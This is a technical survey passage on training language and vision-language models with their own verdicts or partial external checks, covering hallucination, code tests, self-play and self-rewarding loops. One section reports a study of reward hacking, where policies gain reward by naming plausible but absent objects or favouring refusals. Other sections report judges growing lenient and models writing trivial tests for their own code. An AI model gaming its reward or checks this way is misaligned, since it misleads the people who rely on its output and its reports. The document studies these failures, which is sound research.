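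Zhou and colleagues tested each part of the reward separately. The figures are averages over their benchmarks.

| Reward | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66.6 | 68.1 |
| Own probability only | 68.5 | 68.1 |
| Image–text score only | 67.5 | 69.2 |
| Both | 72.4 | 72.0 |

Without the image–text score, the smaller model gained about 2 points and the larger one almost nothing. The image–text score alone also did little. Adding the policy's own probability probably helped because a sentence can match the picture and still be clumsy or fail to address the request.

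These averages mix hallucination tests with other tasks. Zhou and colleagues also measured hallucination more directly, as the share of descriptions that name at least one object missing from the image. They used 500 photographs from COCO, a collection in which people have labelled the objects. For the smaller model, this share was 48.8% before training. After three rounds, it was lower when the reward depended more on the image–text score: 40.8% with $\lambda$ at 0.1, 28.2% at 0.5 and 21.0% at 0.9.

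Contrary to what the cat example suggests, training on the model's own judgments reduced hallucinations in the same study. As a baseline, Zhou and colleagues had LLaVA-1.5 choose the better of two of its own descriptions and trained it on those choices. In the smaller model, the share of descriptions with an invented object fell from 48.8% to 24.0%, nearly as low as with CLIP's help. In the larger model, it fell from 48.3% to 37.0%, compared with 28.0% with CLIP's help. Scores on a test of everyday conversation about images also dropped, by about 2 points for the smaller model and about 5 for the larger one.

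CLIP is only partly an external anchor here, because Zhou and colleagues chose a CLIP model whose visual encoder matches the one in LLaVA-1.5. An encoder converts the image into the numbers the rest of the model uses. If it represents the grey cushion much as it would a cat, the policy and the scorer both start from the same mistake. The detector Zhang and colleagues used is a separately trained model, so it is less likely to make the same mistake about the cushion.

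A relevance score for a whole sentence is also insensitive to how the objects are related. "A cat beside a sofa" and "a cat on a sofa" name the same objects, so CLIP may score them almost equally.

Some evidence suggests that the descriptions eventually contained few errors the reward could detect. In the first round, the average reward was 0.489 for preferred descriptions and 0.455 for rejected ones, a difference of 0.033. By the fifth round, both averages had risen and the difference had narrowed to 0.027. Zhou and colleagues regard the closer pairs as harder and therefore more instructive, but a reward that could no longer distinguish good descriptions from bad ones would produce the same pattern.

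### Asking about one object at a time

A model may know what is in an image better than its descriptions suggest. In an example from *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026), LLaVA-1.5 described a wall clock that wasn't there, but answered no when asked whether the image contained a clock.

They measured how often this happens on 500 COCO photographs. For each invented object in the model's descriptions, they asked the model whether the object was present and deleted it if the model answered no. This lowered the share of descriptions with an invented object from 49.0% to 36.0%, and the share of mentioned objects that were invented from 14.3% to 9.3%.

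The second pair of figures gives an estimate of the blind spot. Of every 100 objects mentioned, about 14.3 were invented. LLaVA-1.5 must have denied about 5.5 of these to bring the invented share down to 9.3%, so it confirmed the other 8.8, or about 60% of its own invented objects. The question did not include the description, so these confirmations are mostly cases of incapacity, though a general tendency to answer yes may account for some. The model could recognise the remaining 40% as errors but made them anyway while writing.

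Chen and colleagues built a training method, OSCAR, to use this ability. The method explores a tree of possible descriptions, branching at each sentence, and uses two rewards. The first is the model's own probability that a sentence mentions only things in the image. The second applies to a complete description and is zero if the description names an object missing from the dataset's labels. Otherwise, the model scores the description's logic and fluency. The method therefore relies partly on external labels, despite the name "self-calibration". The table shows what each part contributed for the 7-billion-parameter model after one round.

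| Reward | Descriptions with an invented object |
|---|---|
| Before training | 49.0% |
| Own verdicts on sentences | 46.7% |
| Own verdicts, with tree search | 45.6% |
| Labels and quality score, with tree search | 44.0% |
| Everything | 32.0% |

The model's own verdicts alone removed only 2.3 of the 49 points. The labels alone also did little, and the large gain came from using both. This makes sense if the labels catch objects that the model would wrongly confirm, while the sentence scores show where in a description the errors began. But the effect of self-judging seems to depend heavily on the set-up. In a separate comparison, Chen and colleagues report 38.4% for a self-rewarding baseline with an ordinary search.

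The label check would catch the cat, because COCO has a category for cats. But COCO has no category for lamps, so an invented floor lamp would pass, as would a real object described with the wrong colour or position. The main hallucination test has the same limitation because it relies on the same kind of labels. On AMBER, a benchmark with separate annotations, the share of responses with hallucinations also fell over three rounds, from 31.2% to 17.2%, so the improvement was not limited to satisfying the COCO labels. The model became slightly less thorough, as the share of objects present that it mentioned fell from 49.6% to 45.7%.

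Training on a stronger model's accurate descriptions can increase hallucinations, because it does not enable the weaker model to perceive the details described. Chen and colleagues also trained LLaVA-1.5 on 10,000 descriptions written by Qwen3-VL-8B, a stronger model. The share of AMBER responses with hallucinations rose from 31.2% to 62.7%. They argue that Qwen3-VL-8B described details that LLaVA-1.5 could not make out, so LLaVA-1.5 learned to guess at such details. Longer descriptions would also give it more chances to make a mistake.

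### Consistency between long and short answers

*Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* (Han, Hao and colleagues, 2025) uses short questions without object labels. The model writes three answers to each prompt. A program turns the claims in each answer into yes-or-no questions, and the same model answers them. The answer with fewer denied claims becomes the preferred one for DPO. GPT-4 extracts claims about attributes and relations but does not judge whether they are true.

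One round of training cut the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's descriptions with invented objects from 53.6% to 4.7% on Object HalBench, another test based on COCO, and the share of its AMBER responses with hallucinations from 36.4% to 10.3%. The share of real objects it mentioned hardly changed, from 51.4% to 50.2%, so the model did not improve just by saying less. The newer Qwen2.5-VL-7B hallucinated less to begin with and improved less, going from 15.1% to 11.5% on Object HalBench and from 26.6% to 25.2% on AMBER.

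The extra information comes from asking the same model in two ways and comparing the answers. A hallucination passes if the model repeats it in the short answer. Han and colleagues estimated this risk by checking 100 short answers from LLaVA-1.5 by hand. When the model answered yes, it was right 97% of the time about whether an object was present, 82% about attributes and 74% about relations.

A judge whose yes answers are right 97% of the time can still accept more than 3% of invented objects, because most objects in a description are real. On Chen and colleagues' photographs, a judge that always answered yes would be right about 86% of the time. With that mix of objects, a judge with the 97% figure would accept nearly a fifth of the invented ones. Chen and colleagues' figures imply that about three-fifths were accepted. The two studies used different questions, and 100 answers split among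 three types is a small sample, but neither result justifies treating a yes as proof.

For descriptions, Han and colleagues trained only on questions about whether objects exist, because these gave the best results. A description of a grey cat on the sofa would pass this check even if the cat there were black. They used questions about attributes and relations for a second set of training data, based on answers to questions about images.

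### Answering from the model's own description

In *Vision-SR1*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's description of an image contains enough information to answer a question about it. The model first sees the image and writes a description, its reasoning and an answer. Then it answers the question again from the description alone. If the second answer is right, the description earns a reward.

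An answer is "right" if it matches the label. The model checks the description, but the standard for correctness comes from outside the model, in the method's roughly 47,000 labelled questions.

A false description can still earn the full reward. Suppose a photograph shows two dogs, and the question is how many animals there are. A description of a dog and a cat leads to the correct answer, two. Details irrelevant to the question can also be false without affecting the reward.

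Li and colleagues compared this method with training on the same questions but rewarding only the final answer. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the average score over seven benchmarks was 41.5 before training, 50.7 with the answer reward alone and 52.2 with both the answer and description rewards. On HallusionBench (HallBench), the scores were 51.7, 66.6 and 68.9. Labelled answers produced most of the improvement, and the model's check of its own descriptions added a little more.

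They also counted how often a model gave the right answer despite an inadequate description, meaning one from which Gemini 2.5 Flash could not answer the question. With the description reward, the reported average rate fell from 10.4% to 9.4% for the 3-billion-parameter model and from 10.1% to 9.8% for the 7-billion-parameter one. However, these averages do not match the seven benchmark scores printed beside them, which for the larger model average 8.7% both with and without the reward. Gemini did not see the image, so the description of a dog and a cat would count as adequate here too.

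### A frozen judge with a small vote

Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Judge Themselves*, used no labels and no outside tools. Their policy answers each question about an image eight times, and each solution starts with a reward equal to its answer's share of the votes. A frozen copy of the original model gives the solution a score $s$ between 0 and 1 for correctness, reasoning and use of the image, and the reward is multiplied by

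$$g(s) = 1 + 0.2\,\sigma(s - 0.95) - 0.2\,\sigma(0.40 - s)$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The formula limits the judge's influence to 20% in either direction, but with these settings the multiplier ranges only from about 0.94 for the worst score to 1.03 for the best.

Suppose five of the eight solutions miscount the objects in a diagram in the same way, and three count correctly. Even if the judge gives the wrong solutions 0 and the correct ones 1, the wrong ones receive 5/8 × 0.94, or about 0.59, and the correct ones 3/8 × 1.03, or about 0.39. With eight attempts, the judge can change which answer receives the higher reward only if the votes are tied. A visual mistake that most attempts share is therefore rewarded more than the correct answer, even if the judge detects it. The judge can still favour better solutions among those that share an answer.

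The method still improved mathematical reasoning with images. Training with it on geometry problems raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on MathVision, a competition-style test, from 25.0% to 30.9%, while training on majority votes raised it to 27.5%. Majority voting harmed some models. For example, it lowered Qwen2-VL-2B's score from 12.8% to 9.6%, while the combined reward raised it from 12.8% to 16.3%.

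Training with majority voting on one set of geometry problems also lowered the model's accuracy on ChartQA, a test of reading charts, from 85.7% to 82.6%. With the combined reward, accuracy rose to 86.3%. Wu and colleagues did not use a hallucination benchmark, so these results do not show whether the model invents fewer objects. They acknowledge that the frozen judge's ability limits how far the system can improve.

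### When the policy learns to satisfy a visual check

A tool that detects hallucinations in ordinary answers may work less well once a policy trains against it. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studied how policies gain reward without doing the task better. Most of the rewards were simple rules rather than the model's own verdicts, so the results apply more to external anchors than to self-judging. Yao, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL models with 2 to 32 billion parameters to answer harmless requests about images and refuse dangerous ones. A much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, then assessed the outputs.

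The weakest reward depended only on the form of the response and favoured refusals. The evaluator classed 42.6% of the smallest model's outputs as reward hacking on clear-cut requests and 48.1% on ambiguous ones. For the largest model, the rate on clear-cut requests was 18.3%. But the evaluator still judged 54.9% of that model's outputs worse than those it produced before reinforcement learning.

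A better reward, which also checked for keywords from a reference answer, lowered the smallest model's hacking rate to 25.5%. Yao and colleagues then added a keyword check for visual evidence, which raised the rate to 27.7% on clear-cut requests and from 30.6% to 36.7% on ambiguous ones. A policy can satisfy such a check by naming things that might be in the image, even if they aren't. In the sofa photograph, the word "cat" could earn a bonus for visual detail.

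On chart questions, Yao and colleagues found that a vision-language model was a better check than keywords and reduced the hacking. But the same model was also the study's evaluator. If it misreads a chart the same way in both roles, the policy is rewarded for the misreading and the evaluation does not count it as a failure.

Yao and colleagues conclude that training creates new failures. Their main evidence is that hacking was often more common among outputs whose reward had risen than among all outputs. This shows that the reward gains went disproportionately to bad answers, but the original model may also have answered those questions badly. The comparisons with the original model's outputs are more convincing because they show that many answers got worse.

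### Do the undetected hallucinations grow?

Two of these studies count hallucinations after each round of training. The table shows the share of descriptions with at least one invented object after training with Zhou and colleagues' image–text score and with Chen and colleagues' combination of self-verdicts and object labels.

| Round | Image–text score, 7B | Image–text score, 13B | Object labels, 7B | Object labels, 13B |
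|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48.8% | 48.3% | 49.0% | 44.8% |
| 1 | 26.6% | 36.0% | 32.0% | 16.4% |
| 2 | 23.0% | 36.0% | 28.6% | 7.8% |
| 3 | 21.0% | 28.0% | 27.6% | 5.4% |
| 4 | 19.0% | 27.4% | – | – |
| 5 | 18.3% | 28.0% | – | – |

The totals fall quickly and then, in most cases, level off. Neither study separates the remaining errors into those the judge would reject and those it would accept, so the share of undetected errors could be growing even as the totals fall, as in the earlier example of the blind judge. Both methods also had outside help.

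The results without such help suggest that some undetected errors disappear. Before training, 49% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's descriptions in Chen and colleagues' test contained an invented object, and 36% contained one that the model confirmed when asked. If self-judging removed only the errors the model could recognise, the total could not fall much below 36%. Yet it fell to 24.0% when Zhou and colleagues trained the same model on its own choices, and to less than 5% when Han and colleagues used its short answers. The three studies used different prompts and photographs, but the choice of images probably doesn't explain so large a difference.

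One possible explanation is that the model learns a general habit. If training penalises an invented clock and an invented potted plant, the model may become more careful about naming objects it expects to find in a living room. That would also remove some invented cats that the judge would have accepted. Generalisation would therefore reduce undetected errors here, whereas in the earlier case an undetected error grew because a method spread across questions.

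In the self-scoring experiment by Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, the model did worse on HallBench after training. The judge gave one overall score to a long piece of reasoning, which gives it more opportunity to defer than a short question about a single object. HallBench also tests answers to questions rather than descriptions, so the two kinds of result may not conflict. The largest improvements come from LLaVA-1.5, which invented objects in about half of its descriptions. A newer model makes fewer of these easy mistakes, and a larger share of its remaining errors may involve things it cannot perceive.

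Repeating Chen and colleagues' yes-or-no test after every round would give a clearer answer. Researchers could ask both the original model and the current one about each invented object, and count how many each model confirms. The original model's count would show whether old blind spots were shrinking, and the current model's count would show whether new ones were forming. None of the training studies described here reports these counts over several rounds.

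## Code: judging by reading against judging by running

Unlike a description of a photograph, code can be checked by running it. The Python function below should count the prices that are at most a given limit.

```python
def count_affordable(prices, limit):
    """Count the prices that are at most the limit."""
    count = 0
    for price in prices:
        if price < limit:
            count += 1
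    return count
```

The function has a clear name, an accurate description and a tidy loop. But it uses `<` where it needs `<=`, so it doesn't count prices equal to the limit. Programmers call a mistake like this, at the edge of a range, an off-by-one error. With prices of €3, €5 and €8 and a limit of €5, the function returns 1 instead of 2. A judge that reads the program has to notice the missing `=`, while a test that runs it on these prices and compares the result with 2 will reject it regardless of how well the code is written otherwise.

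### How often a model accepts its own wrong programs

Zhou measured this on LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems with tests. Qwen3-1.7B wrote programs for 120 recent problems, then judged them by reading only the problem and the code. Hidden tests showed which programs were correct. The model could reason at length before answering, so its low accuracy was not artificial, unlike on the school mathematics problems.

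In each of three runs, about 100 programs were syntactically valid, and about 30% of these passed the tests. The judge accepted 88% of the correct programs and 44.5% of the wrong ones, which gives a judge–truth gap of 27.5 points. Wrong programs outnumbered correct ones by more than two to one, so if these verdicts were used as rewards, about 54% of the rewarded programs would be wrong.

*On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) gives some reasons for such mistakes, based on a manual analysis of verdicts from older models, including GPT-4. In 37% of the cases where the judge wrongly accepted a program, it overlooked faulty behaviour, such as a missing check for null values that the task explicitly requested. In another 32%, it did not know about other code that a correct solution needed to use. The judge also rightly rejected a few wrong programs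 that had passed the tests.

### Choosing the judge's favourite

Zhou also tested using the judge to choose among programs. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of the 120 problems, and Zhou picked one at random from those the judge accepted.

| | A single program | The judge's choice of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's pass rate | 47% | 88% |
| Share passing the tests | 27% | 29% |
| Judge–truth gap | 20 points | 58.8 points |

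(The gap for a single program is smaller than in the first experiment because that one counted only programs with a readable verdict.)

Much of the rise in the pass rate is arithmetic. If a judge accepted each wrong program with a probability of 40%, independently of the others, it would accept at least one of 16 more than 99.9% of the time. The share passing the tests barely moved, which is more surprising because, given the acceptance rates in the first experiment, about 46% of accepted programs should be correct.

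However, those rates pool easy and hard problems. Suppose the model gets all 16 programs right on an easy problem and all 16 wrong on a hard one. If the judge accepts more programs on the easy problem, the pooled rates suggest that it can tell right programs from wrong ones, but its choice among the 16 cannot improve the outcome on either problem. This probably explains part of the result.

The verdicts also depended heavily on the judge's instructions. When Llama 3.1 8B judged the same 1,920 programs, it underrated its chosen programs by 10.6 points under a strict prompt and overrated them by 72.2 points under a more lenient one.

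This experiment shows that selecting programs by the judge's verdict can make them look much better while hardly improving them. It cannot show what repeated training would do, because no model was trained on the selected programs and all 16 candidates came from the same unchanged policy. Training might make the wrong programs more convincing, or the policy might learn something from the correct programs the judge also accepts.

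### What a test leaves out

Running a program provides an external anchor, but a test consists of an input and an expected output, and someone has to choose both.

A poorly chosen input can hide the error. If the limit in the example were €6 instead of €5, the faulty function would correctly return 2. This test has 100% *line coverage*, meaning that it runs every line of the function.

Human-written tests have such gaps too. *Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that was meant to find every distinct set of three numbers in a list that add up to zero. It passed the human-written tests but mishandled repeated numbers, as in −2, 1, 1, 1, 1. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026) describes the same problem in open-source projects. Researchers inspected model-written versions of 212 changes and found that a high pass rate on a project's tests did not guarantee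 correct code.

Formal verification can close this gap. In *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025), a model trains on programs that a verifier has proved to meet a formal specification. The proof covers every input the specification allows. But if the specification requires "less than the limit" where the user wanted "at most the limit", the verifier will accept a function with the same error.

The expected output can be wrong in the same way. If a model reads "at most €5" as "below €5", it may write both the faulty function and a test that expects 1, which the function then passes. *Learning to Solve and Verify* (2025) describes an early training loop in which one model writes programs and tests and learns from pairs that agree. That loop would count the faulty function and test as a correct pair.

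### Tests written after the code

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how much a faulty program misleads a model that writes tests for it. They collected faulty programs from five models and kept only those that passed at least half of the existing tests, so that the faults were not too obvious. A new test counted as detecting a fault if the faulty program failed it and a correct program passed it.

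The models' tests detected about 14% of the faults when written in the same conversation as the faulty code, and 25% when written in a new conversation from the task description alone. Asking for step-by-step reasoning or a review of the tests did not eliminate this difference.

The difference between the two figures seems to come from the models deferring to the candidate code, because the same models found more faults when they did not see it. They may have missed the remaining faults because they were not capable of finding them, or because the inputs did not expose the errors.

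Konstantinou and colleagues also counted how often the tests made the faulty program behave differently from the correct one, regardless of the expected output. Tests written from the description alone often did this less than tests written with the code in view, yet they detected more faults. The tests written with the code in view must therefore often have triggered the faulty behaviour but checked for the wrong result. Line coverage was above 95% in most set-ups and did not explain the difference. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) likewise reports that tests generated from buggy code often treat the bug as intended behaviour, and that coverage measured on such code is a poor indicator of whether the tests will find the bug.

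### A misreading that execution confirms

Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026), in *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?*, put this kind of shared mistake into a training loop. They first trained Qwen3-4B-Base to read "at most n" as "below n", the error in the example function. The model then wrote short specifications, each with a program and an input, and the program's output served as the answer key. From the specification and input alone, the model predicted the output eight times. It trained on the predictions that matched the key, except on tasks where all eight or none matched.

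In the first round of one run, the researchers could check 431 tasks of this kind, and the executed program gave the misread count on all of them. After three rounds, the model gave the true count in at most 3% of samples in all four runs. In the two runs with light initial training on the misreading, the misread answer rose from 75% of samples to 83% and 88%. In the other two, it fell from about 92% to 81%, but other wrong answers took its place.

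Chauhan and colleagues then took the answer key from programs written by the original model, which did not have the misreading. The share of true counts rose to between 23% and 58% after three rounds. This is close to a best case, because the researchers knew in advance which model did not have the error.

A correct key did not always help. The researchers had also taught the model to count from zero when asked for the "k-th smallest" number in a list. It made this mistake in almost every sample, so its predictions rarely matched the correct key and the loop had little to train on. After six rounds in one run, the share of samples with the error had fallen only from 100% to 96%.

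A better answer key also cannot help when the mistake is in the specification. The researchers asked the model for tasks in which no item equalled the limit. The model sometimes wrote that the limit itself "does not count" instead of choosing such inputs. Any program that follows that specification gives the misread count.

Training on executed results did correct mistakes about Python itself. The original model predicted that Python would round 54.5 to 55 (Python gives 54), and it made this kind of mistake in 61% of samples. After training, the rate was 4%. Running a program can't show whether the code does what the person who requested it meant.

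The corrections had side effects. In the run that continued for six rounds with the better key, the model reached 88% on cases where the misreading had led to wrong answers. But it got worse when no number in the list equalled the limit, where the misreading gives the right answer. In those cases it overcounted in 46% of samples, up from 7%, often by including the next number above the limit. A developer who tested only the cases affected by the old error would have thought the problem was nearly fixed.

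### How often generated tests are wrong

In *How well LLM-based test generation techniques perform with newer LLM versions?* (2026), only 56% to 59% of LLM-generated tests passed when run. In *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (2026), 72.1% of 14,320 sets of results from generated tests were usable. Wrong expected outputs, which coverage tools cannot detect, accounted for 15.6% of the failures.

The measured share of correct tests can vary widely, even for one model on one benchmark. *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by Wang, Yang and colleagues, reports that 20.6% of the tests Qwen2.5-Coder-7B wrote for LiveCodeBench problems were correct. *ZeroCoder* (2026), by Fan, Liu and colleagues, reports 84.4%. The two studies used different prompts and different selections of problems, so neither number is a general measure of the model's accuracy at writing tests.

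A correct test can also miss most faults. Fan and colleagues found that 99.4% of Qwen3-4B's tests for LiveCodeBench were correct, but each test caught on average only 9.3% of the small faults that a program had inserted into correct solutions. Finding an input that exposes a particular faulty program is harder. In *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025), the best of 13 open and commercial models found one 43.8% of the time.

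Inaccurate tests can still be useful in large numbers. Wang, Yang and colleagues consider a developer who generates many tests and picks the program that passes the most. They prove that adding tests makes a correct program ever more likely to beat a wrong one if, and only if, this quantity is positive:

$$\mu = p(1-a) - (1-p)b$$

Here $p$ is the share of tests that are correct, $a$ the chance that a wrong program passes a correct test, and $b$ the chance that it passes a wrong test. The proof assumes that correct programs pass every correct test and fail every wrong one. For one trained model, $a$ was 36.5% and $b$ was 9.1%. At those rates, more tests would help as long as more than about one in eight were correct.

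The formula doesn't protect against a misunderstanding shared by the code and the tests, because $b$ can then be very high. Suppose 80% of the tests for the example function expect the misread count, and the function passes all of these and fails the rest. Then $\mu$ is 0.2 − 0.8, or −0.6, and every additional test makes the faulty function more likely to be chosen. A wrong majority vote has the same problem, and a low average $b$ across many problems can hide it.

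### Training the coder and the tester together

If weak tests limit the reward, a developer can also train the model that writes the tests. Wang, Yang and colleagues trained one model to write both code and tests. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share of correct tests on LiveCodeBench rose from 28.6% to 57.7%, and accuracy at writing code rose from 26.9% to 31.2%. Their method needs no reference programs, but it uses existing tests to decide which of the model's programs are correct, so the reward does not depend on the model's judgment alone.

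If one model writes both the programs and the tests, and is shown the program it is testing, it can get easy rewards by writing trivial tests for its own code. The *Code-A1* method therefore uses separate models with opposing rewards. The coder gets a higher reward when its programs pass, and the tester gets a higher reward when its tests are valid and the programs fail them. A reference solution checks each test and supplies the right output if the expected one is wrong. With 7-billion-parameter models, the coder's average score rose from 68.4% to 70.7%, about the same as with human-written tests (70.4%). Only 37% of the trained tester's own expected outputs were correct, so the method relied heavily on the reference solution to correct them.

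Fan and colleagues removed the outside answers. Their model writes eight programs and eight tests for each problem, and a computer runs every program on every test. A rule selects programs that appear reliable from the pattern of passes, and the coder earns a reward for these. The tester earns a reward for tests that a selected program passes but slightly altered copies of it fail. The table gives Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's average accuracy at writing code.

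| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 34.7% |
| Coder only, with a fixed set of its own tests | 31.1% |
| Coder only, with new tests of its own at each step | 32.9% |
| Coder and tester, no labels | 35.1% to 39.8% |
| Coder and tester, with ten labelled problems | 42.2% |

Training only the coder on the model's own tests made the coder worse. Training both the coder and the tester helped, though the size of the gain depended on the selection rule. During training, the share of selected programs that were wrong fluctuated and sometimes rose. Fan and colleagues call this *selector drift* and attribute it to fixed rules that no longer suit the coder and tester as they change. For the last row, they adjusted the rule before each step using ten problems with known answers, and also trained on those problems.

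When every program fails a test, the test may be wrong or the programs may all share a bug, and it is hard to tell which without known answers. *CoSPlay* (2026), a method for improving programs and tests together without training, takes both possibilities into account. Deleting every test that all the programs fail would discard some that could reveal a shared bug.

### Bugs that nobody would write

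Even a correct test leaves some things unmeasured. In *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to invent bugs and fix them. The model edits a correct program so that it fails at least one test, then makes four attempts to repair it. It earns a reward for each repair that passes every test and for each bug that is neither too easy nor too hard to fix. The tests and the original programs came from an existing benchmark, so the model's misunderstandings could not affect the expected outputs.

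The tests showed whether a bug was fixed, but not whether anyone would make that mistake. In the example function, writing `<` for `<=` is a realistic bug. Adding 7 to the count whenever the list has exactly three prices would also make the tests fail, but practising on that bug teaches little about ordinary programming errors.

During training, the model got better at fixing bugs it had invented. Its success on more realistic bugs rose at first and then fell, most clearly on bugs that people had written or edited. To counter this, Choi and colleagues added 900 reference bugs, drawn equally from four sources. The model practised fixing them and received a higher reward for inventing bugs that resembled them. The table shows the share of bugs fixed on 127 separate tasks.

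| Source of the bug | Plain self-play | With reference bugs |
|---|---|---|
| People altering correct programs | 63.7% | 65.0% |
| People editing a model's faulty program | 31.5% | 37.0% |
| Errors by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 8.7% | 21.3% |
| Errors by gpt-oss-20b | 12.6% | 21.3% |
| Average | 29.1% | 36.1% |

The average before training was 25.8%, so even plain self-play ended slightly ahead overall. Most of the gain from the reference bugs came on errors made by models. On bugs written by people, the gain was 1.3 points, or about two tasks out of 127. The evidence for a decline on human bugs therefore comes mainly from the training curves. The size of any decline is unclear because the paper's figures for the untrained model on these bugs are inconsistent with its other results.

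As few as 50 reference bugs helped, but their source mattered. With only human-written bugs as references, the model fixed 67.5% of human-written bugs, the highest share of any version. It fixed only 11.8% and 11.0% of the two kinds of model error, about half as many as with the mixed set.

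## What happens over many rounds

Measuring once before training and once after cannot show whether undetected errors compound, which would mean that they keep increasing over many rounds. Suppose 20% of a policy's answers contain errors that the judge misses, and the figure is 35% after one round. If the errors compound, the figure will continue to 45%, 55% and so on. It could also level off at some limit, for example because the judge already accepts nearly everything, stay at 35% because later rounds only reproduce what the first one taught, or fall back towards 20%.

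An error's rate can stay flat over many rounds either because a limit is holding it back or because the model is merely reproducing the error. An error held back by a limit may start growing again if the limit moves, for example because the questions get harder, whereas nothing is driving up an error that the model merely reproduces.

### A jump to the ceiling

Zhou extended the experiment on school mathematics from two rounds to five, with three random seeds and 128 test questions. The judge's acceptance rate climbed to about 90% and stayed there, while accuracy rose by an average of only 2.4 percentage points (± 3.5). In the shorter run, acceptance had already reached 94% by the second measurement, apparently after a single update. So most of the damage happened right away, and the later rounds changed it little.

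Acceptance cannot rise far beyond 90%, and training data also runs short near that level. A preference pair requires both an accepted and a rejected answer among the policy's four answers to a question. If the verdicts were independent, about 72% of questions would supply a pair at an acceptance rate of 72%, but only 34% would at a rate of 90%. Acceptance appears to have saturated near a ceiling, and the extra rounds did not teach the policy to avoid the errors that the judge accepted.

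A loop can also level off after a real improvement. In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma 3 4B on puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Each puzzle has exactly one solution, so they could measure the model's true accuracy, though it trained only on its own verdicts. The model judged each answer several times, and they discarded answers on which its verdicts were too evenly split.

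Accuracy rose from 31.0% to 40.7% in the first round, and the model also became a more accurate judge. The best results after the second and third rounds were 43.3% and 44.1%. These later gains are less certain than they look, because Qi and colleagues tried several thresholds for discarding answers in each round. With the first round's threshold throughout, accuracy after the three rounds was 40.7%, 43.3% and 42.5%.

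After two rounds of self-judging, one round of training with true answers raised accuracy to 52.6%. The model could therefore still learn more, and accuracy had plateaued because the model's own verdicts no longer supplied useful information.

### When the judge changes too

In both of those experiments, researchers knew the right answers. A general assistant's tasks often have no known right answer, so the evidence over several rounds is harder to interpret. Yuan and colleagues count three iterations of their method, but the first is the training on human data, so only two used the model's own scores. The table gives their results for Llama 2 70B.

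| | Before self-rewarding | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against GPT-4 Turbo, graded by GPT-4 | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Judge's agreement with people, by pair | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Responses given full marks that people ranked first | 41.5% | 44.3% | 43.2% |
| Average response length (characters) | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| School mathematics problems solved | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |
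| Factual questions answered | 35.5% | 33.1% | 31.9% |

The win rate rose by about 5 points in each round, with no sign of a plateau. Yuan and colleagues also compared responses to 50 instructions themselves, without knowing which model wrote each response, and their judgments broadly agreed with GPT-4's. But scores fell slightly on the two tests in the table that have fixed correct answers. Yuan and colleagues suggest this happened because their training prompts had little to do with the tasks in those tests, which may well be the whole explanation.

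GPT-4 did most of the grading, so the win rate cannot reveal a mistake that GPT-4 also misses. A longer response has room for more false claims, and a grader that favors detail may reward it for them. The measure of judging uses people's responses to a fixed set of about 190 instructions, so it shows only whether the judge improved on those responses, not how it treats the mistakes that the trained policy now makes. In Zhou's experiment, a frozen judge increasingly accepted such mistakes.

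*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) describes a loop that trains the judge as well. The same model takes a third role, the meta-judge, which reads two judgements of one response and picks the more accurate. The researchers ran four rounds on Llama 3 8B, training the judge only in the first two. They compared this with ordinary self-rewarding, correcting for response length in both. The win rates were again based on GPT-4's judgements.

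| Round | Win rate, self-rewarding | Win rate, meta-rewarding | Agreement with people, self-rewarding | Agreement with people, meta-rewarding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.5% | 25.5% | 63.2% | 63.2% |
| 1 | 26.9% | 27.9% | 63.0% | 57.7% |
| 2 | 30.4% | 32.7% | 64.1% | 66.6% |
| 3 | 34.9% | 35.5% | 60.2% | 63.4% |
| 4 | 35.5% | 39.4% | 61.5% | 63.0% |

Ordinary self-rewarding training leveled off in the fourth round, while the version with a meta-judge kept improving. Yet its judge's agreement with people fell, recovered and fell again, ending no higher than it started. The policy can improve without a better judge, since even a mediocre judge gives some useful signal, so a rising win rate is poor evidence that the judging has improved.

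The judge also became more lenient. Its average score for a fixed set of responses from the original model rose from 4.1 to above 4.7 out of 5 over the two rounds of judge training. Zhou, by contrast, had found a pass rate that rose because the answers changed while the judge stayed frozen.

The meta-judge probably caused this. When two judgements gave different scores, it preferred the higher one 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second, and each such preference trained the judge to score more generously. The bias compounded for at least two rounds. It then had little room to grow, because the meta-judge already chose the higher score in almost every pair and the judge's scores were close to the maximum. The researchers acknowledge that having so many scores near the maximum made it harder to tell good responses apart.

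### Revising a text is different from training a model

Scores can drift from quality even without training. In *self-refinement*, a model writes a text, then criticises and rewrites it several times. *Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu et al., 2024) followed six models through ten rounds of self-refinement on translation, mathematics and writing sentences that contain a given list of words.

One example is a Yoruba sentence about four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic and no longer are. GPT-4 first translated it as a sentence about four non-diabetic rats that had developed diabetes. After two revisions, the wording was slightly different but the meaning was the same. A human rater gave both versions −11 on a scale from −25 to 0, where 0 is a perfect translation. GPT-4 also gave the first version −11, but it gave the revised version 0.

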